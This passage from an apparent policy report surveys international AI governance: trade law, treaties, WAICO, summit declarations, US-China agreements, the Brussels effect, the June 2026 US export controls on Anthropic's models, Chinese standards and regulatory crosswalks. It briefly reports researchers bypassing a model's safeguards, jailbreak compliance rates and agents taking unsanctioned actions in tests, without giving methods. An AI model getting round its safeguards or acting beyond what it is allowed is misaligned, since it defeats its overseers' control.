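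The rule also leaves open which organisations' standards count. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna, the Appellate Body held that an organisation is not an international standardising body if new members can join only by invitation. Governments could therefore argue about whether a text from a new AI organisation deserves the same weight as one from ISO.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is hard to apply to some AI systems because it covers goods. A medical device that contains AI is a good, but a chatbot used over the internet, as frontier models mostly are, is arguably a service. The WTO's rules on services cover standards in much less detail.

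The security exceptions matter even more. The agreement lists national security as a legitimate goal, and members need not disclose information if they consider that doing so would harm their essential security interests. The WTO's main treaty on goods has a broader exception, and governments disagree about who may judge its use. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that panels can review whether the emergency a government invokes exists. The United States maintains that each government may judge its own security interests. It has also blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, so a government that loses can often appeal and leave the case unresolved. The WTO rule is weakest for frontier AI, because governments describe it as a national security matter more readily than any other part of the field.

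### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is open to states outside Europe. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day, but fewer than half of the eligible states had signed by August 2026, according to Magliveras. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members.

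Parties to the convention must ensure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI has violated, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures".

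The convention mentions testing before first use "where appropriate", but specifies no method or threshold. It excludes national defence, allows parties to exempt national security activities, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use. A company could therefore develop a very dangerous model in a member state without the convention applying until release. Parties report on their progress to a conference of all members and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, but there are no inspectors and no compulsory court.

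### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, after eight more joined. In November China's foreign ministry counted 38, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). No G7 country belongs, and India stayed out, according to Outlook Business's *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*.

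Article 3 of the agreement gives the organisation six functions in civilian AI, one of which is to "align and coordinate" members' AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to promote interoperability. As Magliveras describes them, the other functions are matching suppliers with buyers, building skills, scientific and open-source cooperation, supporting the UN's work on AI governance, and working with other international organisations. None of the six involves inspection or testing. Aligning standards also depends on someone else writing them, and the article names no text for members to adopt.

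Every member sits on the Council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 38 countries ratify, 26 will make a quorum and 18 of those, less than half the membership, could carry a decision. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature supplied the first on 6 November. Magliveras points out that with only three members, two would make a quorum. He thinks the organisation could eventually issue binding AI rules and that UN bodies would then find it hard to ignore them.

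China has presented the World AI Cooperation Organization to its members as a platform for exchange that will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development, according to the Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026). Its three priorities are training, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. Members can leave with a year's notice. A government that wanted the organisation to enforce strict safety rules would not have designed it this way, but the design is good for attracting members quickly.

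The World AI Cooperation Organization could still spread standards without adopting any. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) is a set of expert comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. In it, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that training officials and coordinating research gradually shape what people accept as best practice. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. According to Caixin Global, China has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. An official who learned to assess models with Chinese tests will probably use them when writing a national rule.

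This approach relies on network effects, with a government subsidising early adopters, and it may work best in countries with no AI standards of their own to give up. But it's too early to tell whether it will happen. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the rules or simply adopt Chinese ones, and most of the promised projects have barely begun. Blablová also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. She thinks the organisation could make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese models.

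### The United Nations

The UN's advantage is that nearly every state belongs. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. The panel reviews the evidence without recommending policies, and governments use the Dialogue to exchange views. Neither can bind states or set thresholds, and both exclude military AI.

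A white paper by UNSCEB (2024), the board that coordinates the UN's agencies, lists the functions that international institutions can serve in governing AI, including building scientific consensus, setting norms, and monitoring and enforcing rules. The panel and the Dialogue modestly cover the first two, and no UN body is responsible for enforcing AI rules. Magliveras concluded in August that these initiatives could not lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

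The UN also has a technical agency that writes standards, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). At a summit in Seoul, ITU, ISO and IEC pledged to cooperate on AI standards, according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*. The pledge could reduce duplication among the three, but it doesn't oblige any government to use their standards.

### Summit declarations

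Governments have found it much easier to agree on non-binding declarations than on binding treaties. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, the EU and 27 countries agreed to work on identifying thresholds for severe risk. No summit has come closer to a common limit, but China did not sign. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement.

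The latest text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

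Companies can sign a declaration directly, while a treaty applies to them only through national law. Direct signing is useful when a few companies build most of the dangerous systems. However, a declaration commits a company to very little if the company can decide when testing is appropriate.

### What the United States and China have agreed

A treaty on frontier AI would mean little without the United States and China. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the optimistic case. It finds that governments with very different politics keep listing the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. It also finds rough agreement that extra scrutiny should begin between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations of training computation,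 and that developers should test models before release and report serious incidents quickly.

This is good evidence that officials have similar worries, but weaker evidence that they would accept the same rules. A model at the upper end of the proposed band takes ten times as much computation as one at the lower end, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ lies outside the band. The list of dangers is also less settled than it looks, since OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its main safety framework tracks. GCSP's article itself describes the legal instruments as often incompatible.

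The talks between the two governments are a better test, because each side had to agree to the other's wording. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text refers to "SI" and the Chinese text to "AI", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House had said the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence". The sentence on the channel doesn't define "incident".

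When Trump and Xi met again in November, at a summit in Shenzhen, they disagreed publicly about rules. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

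*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) adds that no written statement from the talks included it. A human who approves two hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice is "involved", so the commitment could cover almost any practice. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

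The two governments' agreements so far require almost no sacrifice from either. A dialogue and an incident channel help both sides and give neither a reason to cheat, so rivals can agree to them without trusting each other. The channel may still be valuable, since a government that knows an attack came from a runaway model is less likely to retaliate. But neither government has yet accepted a limit on its own developers for the other's sake, which would be the real evidence that they agree on how strict standards should be.

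### The case that a treaty will come

Supporters of a treaty can point out that few countries have to agree. Most frontier developers work in the United States or China, so a treaty between those two would cover much of the danger. Barrett's result that such treaties stay small matters less when two members are nearly enough. The two governments also meet often, which makes it easier to punish a broken promise, and neither wants terrorists to get hold of a capable model. According to GCSP, Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to prevent that.

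An AI accident more serious than the unsanctioned actions that agents have taken during tests could make voters demand a treaty and give negotiators a reason to hurry. After the Chernobyl accident, states agreed a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents in five months.

There is also diplomatic momentum towards common rules. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI (quoted in Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). On 23 November he called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the British government announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester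 Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 is a sensible place to try because its members include the United States, China, the EU and India.

### The case that it will not

The main obstacle to a treaty on AI safety is verification. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but these measurements show how much computing a developer does, not whether its models are safe. To check a safety test, inspectors would need to run it themselves on a model that the developer's government may regard as a strategic asset. They would also have to find out about models that a company uses only internally. Governments could agree to limits they can't check, but each would have to trust the others to comply.

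The United States is also hostile to international control of AI. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the country rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 it voted against the members of the scientific panel, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. If it objects to a panel that only reviews evidence, it is unlikely to accept inspectors. A new administration could take a different view, but a treaty would still need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

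The technology may also change faster than negotiators can work. Belfield, who favours an international agency, expects building one could take years or decades. A limit on training computation could be obsolete by then if developers learn to get the same abilities with less computation.

The current initiatives are also weaker than they sound. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could weaken or block the Manchester Compact. G20 statements have no legal force, so a compact that did pass would probably resemble the summit declarations more than a treaty.

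The objections are strongest against a treaty that sets a common pass mark for frontier models, and such a treaty is very unlikely to be ready by November 2027. They are much weaker against a treaty that only requires governments to warn each other about serious incidents. That treaty would need no inspectors, wouldn't reveal how a model works, and would still apply as the technology changes if it defined incidents by the harm done. The United States and China could start by writing that definition for the channel they have already agreed to create.

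## Market size and state power

A treaty binds only the governments that agree to it, but a government with a large market, or with leading AI companies on its territory, can change what happens in other countries without their agreement. Several theories hold that this power, much more than efficiency, determines which standard everyone ends up using.

### Choosing between efficient outcomes

The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied international rules on satellites, broadcasting and telephone networks in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He accepted that states often gain from a common rule, but thought the harder question was who gains most. In the earlier game between two blocs, when the benefit of sharing a standard (g) is 3, one bloc gets 7 and the other 5 whichever standard they share. Neither can do better without the other doing worse, so both outcomes are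 efficient, and efficiency gives no reason to prefer either.

Krasner argued that power determines which rules states adopt. A strong state can decide who takes part in the talks, move first so that others have to follow, or change the payoffs by linking the issue to something the other side needs. Weaker states had some success in forums that suited them. In the International Telecommunication Union, where each state has one vote, developing countries won reserved positions for future satellites, although rich countries preferred first come, first served.

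Threats can also produce a common standard that lowers the blocs' combined payoff. Suppose g is only 0.5. Without threats, the blocs keep separate standards and get 4 each. If A can take 2 away from B for refusing A's standard, say by withholding chips, B gets 2 by refusing and 2.5 by switching, so it switches. A then gets 4.5, but the total falls from 8 to 7.

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) bases state power on market size. A government with a huge home market can offer or refuse access to it, and its own firms suffer less if trade shrinks. Drezner then counted only the United States and the EU as great powers in this sense, but China now belongs on the list. He expected global rules to depend on whether the great powers want the same thing and whether other states want it too.

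| Outcome | Do the great powers agree? | Do other states go along willingly? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised | Yes | Yes | Computers everywhere use the same basic Internet protocols |
| Club | Yes | No | Rich countries wrote rules against money laundering and blacklisted states that ignored them |
| Rival | No | Yes, with one power or another | The EU restricts genetically modified crops that American farmers grow freely, and each side recruits followers |
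| Sham | No | No | Governments sign labour conventions that nobody enforces |

### The Brussels effect

In a 2012 article and then a book, *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how the EU can exert power without threats. Its rules on chemicals and privacy spread abroad because global companies found it easier to follow them everywhere than to run two systems.

Bradford set five conditions for a regulator's rules to spread abroad. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other regulators have. It must regulate something that can't escape the rules by moving, which she calls an inelastic target. Companies must also find it impractical to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else, which she calls non-divisibility.

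The EU is a large market, with about 450 million fairly rich residents. But a frontier developer short of computing capacity may lose little by serving it late, because it can sell that capacity elsewhere in the meantime. The EU therefore probably has less leverage over such a company than over a carmaker with spare factory capacity.

The EU's enforcement capacity is uneven. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, but it has only a voluntary code and no harmonised standards to work with. A fine based on turnover also has little effect on a foreign laboratory that gives its model away and has no office or income in Europe.

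Companies will build to the strictest regulator's rule, and on AI the strictest regulator varies by subject. The EU has the strictest rules for hiring tools, and China has the strictest for chatbots that discuss politics. On cyberattacks, the United States was the strictest in June 2026, when its government forced two models off the market. European regulators had not acted against either model.

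The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that supplies European customers, and those customers can't easily move, so a developer can't avoid the Act by moving its headquarters. However, most of the Act's duties begin when a provider puts a model on the European market, so the Act largely doesn't reach a company that uses a powerful model only inside its American offices.

### Can a developer treat Europe differently?

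Non-divisibility is the condition most open to doubt. Suppose following a European rule costs a developer 10 on its European sales and would cost 20 on its sales elsewhere. The developer can make a separate European version, follow the rule everywhere, or leave Europe and lose its profit there.

| Extra cost of two versions | Profit in Europe | Cost of a separate version | Cost of one version everywhere | Cost of leaving Europe | Cheapest choice |
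|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 15 | 30 | 40 | Separate version |
| 25 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 40 | One version everywhere |
| 25 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 25 | Leave Europe |

The European rule spreads only in the middle row.

Developers have taken the other two routes, and have also released products later in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 and to the EU in July. Anthropic opened its Claude website to Americans in July 2023 and to EU residents the following May. When Meta brought its assistant to Europe in March 2025, it offered text chat without the image tools that Americans had. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a model that anyone else could download and adapt, gives no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. They may only use products that others have built with it.

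These cases show that holding back a product or feature is cheap enough to be routine. None of these companies had to train a separate model for Europe. The cases are less clear evidence about the AI Act, because companies mostly blamed data-protection law or general uncertainty, and the Act's duties for such models had not yet begun.

Rules about how a company develops a model are much harder to confine to one region. A thief who copies a model's weights from a server in Virginia has the same model that Europeans use, so a developer can't secure the weights for Europe alone. An assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon also applies everywhere. Europe's influence over frontier developers is therefore likely to be strongest on security and risk assessment, and weakest on what a chatbot may say or which features it has. OpenAI's separate document for regulators, which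 restored a risk that its main framework had dropped, fits this pattern. The document is evidence that Europe changed OpenAI's paperwork, but it doesn't show that the models changed.

The EU softened the Act in 2026 by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real", and Raposo thinks the EU only gave itself more time. She had already criticised the Act as overregulation, so she wanted deeper cuts. If she is right, the strictness condition will still be met, but later.

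The postponement does more damage to expectations. A Canadian firm designing a hiring tool has little reason to build it to European rules for all its customers now, because the deadline is a year away and legislators have already moved it once. The legislators' appeal to competitiveness also suggests that foreign markets now put some pressure on Brussels. The change matters much less for frontier models, because the EU left their developers' duties in force.

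### Washington's control over its developers

The EU has power over AI companies because they want its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, so the US government can control what they supply to the rest of the world.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary review:

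1. The government tests a model's cyber abilities with classified benchmarks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether the results make it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

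Only cyber abilities count towards the designation, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology alone. NIST, which normally handles such measurement, has a consulting role. Gizmodo reported that the White House had also curbed CAISI, the testing centre within NIST. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the line, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. It adds that a foreign developer might worry its own government by handing a model to an American spy agency.

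### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national. Kahn (2026) reported that this included foreigners inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. American law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

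Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. This was an American form of Bradford's mechanism, because a rule for some users became a rule for all when the company couldn't separate them. Blocking a country is much easier than blocking a nationality, and a company with a few months' warning could build identity checks, but this order took effect at once.

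A report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards triggered the export controls. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger version. Anthropic denies this. It says that Fable 5 found some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the controls denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company was already offering them.

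On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the controls if the company falls short.

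The episode also prompted work on a standard. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed way to judge when a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, is serious enough to act on, and it is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. Because Anthropic suffered from the lack of a standard and is helping to write this one, outsiders should check whether the draft would also flag a case that embarrassed the company.

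### Is it a licensing system?

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it got the go-ahead for a broad launch about two weeks later. In the week of the limited launch, the White House also pressed Meta to submit its models, as other large developers already did (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). No law required OpenAI to limit or delay its launch, or developers to submit their models.

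The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" because the government sets the test and influences who gets early access and when models are released. Companies that might resist have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that distrusts this president, and its sharpest warnings, such as early access for one political party, are hypothetical. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Tech Policy Press makes the narrower criticism that the reviews ran for about eight weeks without published criteria, fixed timelines or a legal basis beyond pressure.

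In section 3(c) of the order, the administration denies that the order authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials describe the framework as voluntary, and a Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune that the aim was to keep America ahead in AI while protecting its security. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the order as light-touch compared with the EU's binding rules, but warns that companies that stay out of the framework might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to models.

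Section 3(c) limits only what "this section" authorises, and the June controls rested on export law. When Lutnick withdrew them, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). So for 18 days the United States did require a licence to export two AI models. Since then it has had a voluntary review, but it can still require a licence again. Developers will reasonably treat the review as close to compulsory, but they can't look up the conditions or appeal a refusal as they could under an ordinary licensing law.

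The framework has stayed secret. A White House official told Axios that it was complete by the August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, Axios reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that nobody outside knew whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the think tank's critique, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the EU's AI Office could be legally required to supervise a model without early access to it.

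Washington can delay a model everywhere, but secrecy limits its influence on standards because other countries can't adopt a test they aren't allowed to read. Some European lawmakers responded to the events of June by calling the power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason to build European AI.

### Federal and state rules

The United States hasn't settled on a single domestic rule either. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". In December he ordered agencies to oppose state AI laws he considered burdensome, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court (Washington Legal Foundation (2026)). Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* notes that the order doesn't itself invalidate any state law. California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are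 the likely targets.

Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. A bipartisan House proposal in June would suspend them for three years (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft in September would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate draft would write the control over releases into law, which the executive order avoided. It might also remove the California law that requires developers to keep their published safety promises. A single American rule could be stricter or weaker than the present mix, depending on which provisions survive the negotiations.

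### China's rules at home

China began with binding rules. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. National standards fill in the details. Those with codes beginning GB are mandatory and those beginning GB/T are recommended, although a company preparing its security assessment would be unwise to ignore GB/T 45654, which contains the refusal test.

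The labelling standard, GB 45438, has been mandatory since September 2025. The characters in the visible label on an AI-generated picture must be at least 5 per cent as tall as the picture's shorter side is long, or 54 pixels on a 1,080 by 1,920 picture. On a video, the label must appear for at least two seconds at the start. A sound file can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI". Providers must also put a hidden label in each file's metadata.

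The EU's counterpart is Article 50 of the AI Act. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, using methods that are effective and robust "as far as technically feasible". The duty to disclose a deepfake falls on whoever uses the system to make it. Article 50 gives no sizes or durations, so a European inspector has to judge whether a method was good enough, whereas a Chinese inspector can measure the label on a picture. The two rules don't conflict, because a company can add the large label in China, leave it off elsewhere and put hidden marks in every file.

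Rules on political content are harder to reconcile. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China has viewed model safety primarily as regime security. It cites a benchmark from a think tank under the industry ministry whose "content safety" category includes territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. The EU's code for the most capable models asks developers to assess weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A Chinese developer that passed the benchmark's sovereignty questions would still need to assess those risks before selling in Europe.

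China also promotes its approach abroad. Wong and Fedasiuk list a governance initiative in 2023, a training plan for developing countries in 2024 and a global action plan in 2025. WAICO, the organisation in Shanghai, has followed. They want Washington to join international talks on AI governance, because Chinese-style rules abroad would make exporting easier for Chinese firms and costlier for American ones. They concede that China's engagement may have been more show than substance, but still expect Beijing to gain diplomatically.

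### Do open-weight models carry Chinese tests abroad?

China can't easily produce a Brussels effect through foreign companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. Its influence therefore depends on Chinese exports, led by open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Wong and Fedasiuk worry that the rapid spread of these cheap models could entrench Chinese standards.

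A downloaded model carries some of its maker's choices. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. CAISI is hardly neutral, given its mandate to promote American standards, but anyone can rerun such a test on a downloaded model. Protection against crime evidently carried over less well than political training. The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

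Test standards spread less easily across borders. China's generative AI rules exempt services that aren't offered to the public in China, so an Indonesian start-up running Alibaba's Qwen doesn't have to pass China's refusal test. It can also retrain the model, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, publishing a version retrained on about 300 topics censored in China. Chinese exporters are adopting their customers' tests, at least for ability. When they advertise new models abroad, they mostly quote scores on American benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because foreign programmers recognise them.

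This could change if a foreign government bought Chinese models in bulk and asked for Chinese test reports, which its officials might already know how to read. For now, a widely used open-weight model from China mostly spreads habits, and safety tests barely apply to it. The American framework won't fill that gap in testing. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release and that it depends on companies wanting Washington's favor. Officials have considered separate measures, such as making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches.

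### Where today's rules fit Drezner's scheme

The binding rules on AI are rival standards. The three great powers differ on how strict to be and what to be strict about. The EU cares most about rights, China about political content and the United States about cyberattacks. Most smaller states have no strong position. Half of the 20 that Schwab and colleagues surveyed had no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force, so they are the kind of followers that rival powers compete for.

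In Drezner's terms, the American review is one of the rival standards, because Washington runs it alone. His clubs consist of governments, with the great powers agreed on a rule and pushing others to accept it. The review does resemble a club in who has access to its framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a framework that large companies have read and most open-source developers have not, and reports that campaigners on both left and right want it published.

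Summit declarations and the Paris Call come closer to sham standards, because governments and companies can claim agreement while nobody checks whether they comply. Drezner would expect sham standards where smaller states also resist the great powers, but there is little sign of that on AI. The likelier reason the texts are weak is that the three powers can't agree on anything stronger.

Vocabulary and management systems are partly harmonised. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, and the European text takes most of its terms from ISO and IEC. Neither step forced a government to change how much risk it tolerates.

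Standards for weapons risks are the most likely to converge. The United States, China and the EU all fear a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, and none of them gains from being lenient if the others are strict. If they agreed on a pass mark for safety tests, Drezner's scheme would predict a club standard, and a smaller country with a capable developer would come under pressure to enforce a limit it had not helped set.

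## Crosswalks, mutual recognition and joint testing

Governments that can't agree on one rule can still connect their separate rules, so that work a company does to comply with one regime counts towards another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls this regulatory interoperability. Google's philanthropic arm funded the report, and companies that sell across borders have the most to gain from connected rules. The idea also appeals to governments because each can keep its own laws and pass marks.

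The table lists three ways to do it, starting with the one that commits governments least.

| Device | What governments agree to | What a company saves | What a government has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Nothing, since anyone can publish one | Some of the paperwork | Nothing, since it can still check every document |
| Shared test method | Run a test in the same way | Building a second test, and running it where companies test themselves | That the method measures the right thing |
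| Mutual recognition of results | Accept reports from each other's laboratories | The second test and the second outside assessment | That foreign laboratories are competent and honest |

Under mutual recognition of results, a Canadian laboratory would test a hiring tool against Japan's rules and pass mark, and Japan would accept the report. This is narrower than the mutual recognition that Grossman and colleagues modelled, in which a country admits products that meet only the exporter's rules. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already allows for recognition of results by letting the EU authorise assessors from a country with which it has signed an agreement. Providers of hiring tools would gain little from this, because the Act lets them assess themselves.

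### One duty in three texts

A crosswalk often covers ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The NIST framework has four functions: Govern (roles, policies and culture), Map (how people will use a system and whom it could harm), Measure (testing) and Manage (acting on the results).

The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. A companion document from 2024 adds twelve risk areas for generative AI and more than 200 suggested actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). Nobody can be certified against the framework, but laws can give it legal effect. Colorado's original AI Act let companies base a legal defence on either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, though the state replaced that law in 2026.

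All three texts deal with testing before release.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Control A.6.2.4: "define and document verification and validation measures" and the criteria for using them | Measure 2.3 and 2.5: show that the system is "valid and reliable" in conditions like those it will meet | Article 9: test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose |
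| The release | Control A.6.2.5: have a deployment plan and meet the requirements first | Manage 1.1: decide whether to go ahead | Article 9: test before the system goes on the market |
| Who has to do it | A company that adopts the standard, unless it justifies leaving the control out | Nobody | Every provider of a high-risk system |
| Cost of not doing it | Perhaps the certificate | None | Fines, and possibly removal from the market |

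Suppose a hiring company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tests its tool on 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The ranking changes in 60 pairs, or 3 per cent, which is below the company's limit of 5 per cent. The company can use the same software, logs and report for all three texts. To follow the NIST framework, it would add a note that all the names were common in the United States, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

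For the EU, the company also has to show that it set the 5 per cent limit before it saw the results, and that this limit suits a tool that affects people's jobs. The Act requires test data to reflect the places where customers will use the tool, so the company would need to repeat the test with, for example, Polish and Turkish names. If the ranking then changes in 9 per cent of pairs, the company has to fix the tool regardless of the American result. It also has to sign and date the test reports, keep the technical file for ten years, and show that the tool meets the Act's other requirements, such as cybersecurity.

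The crosswalk shows a match in all three columns, which is correct for the duty to test but gives little idea of how much work is left. Dhiman gives three reasons such tables mislead. A voluntary certificate isn't proof of compliance with a law. ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation while the Act governs individual systems, so one company-wide control may not satisfy a duty that applies to each system. And the Act treats a use as high-risk because it appears on a list, even if measurements under the NIST framework find little risk. Dhiman therefore wants companies to record all three verdicts instead of averaging them.

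### What the mapping studies found

Dhiman compared the three official texts and found that they overlap in eight areas, including data quality, human oversight and suppliers. All three treat governance as continuous, make risk management central, and call for documentation and human oversight. UGAF-ITS, an earlier study that Dhiman describes, reduced the same texts to twelve controls for intelligent transport systems, also grouped into eight areas.

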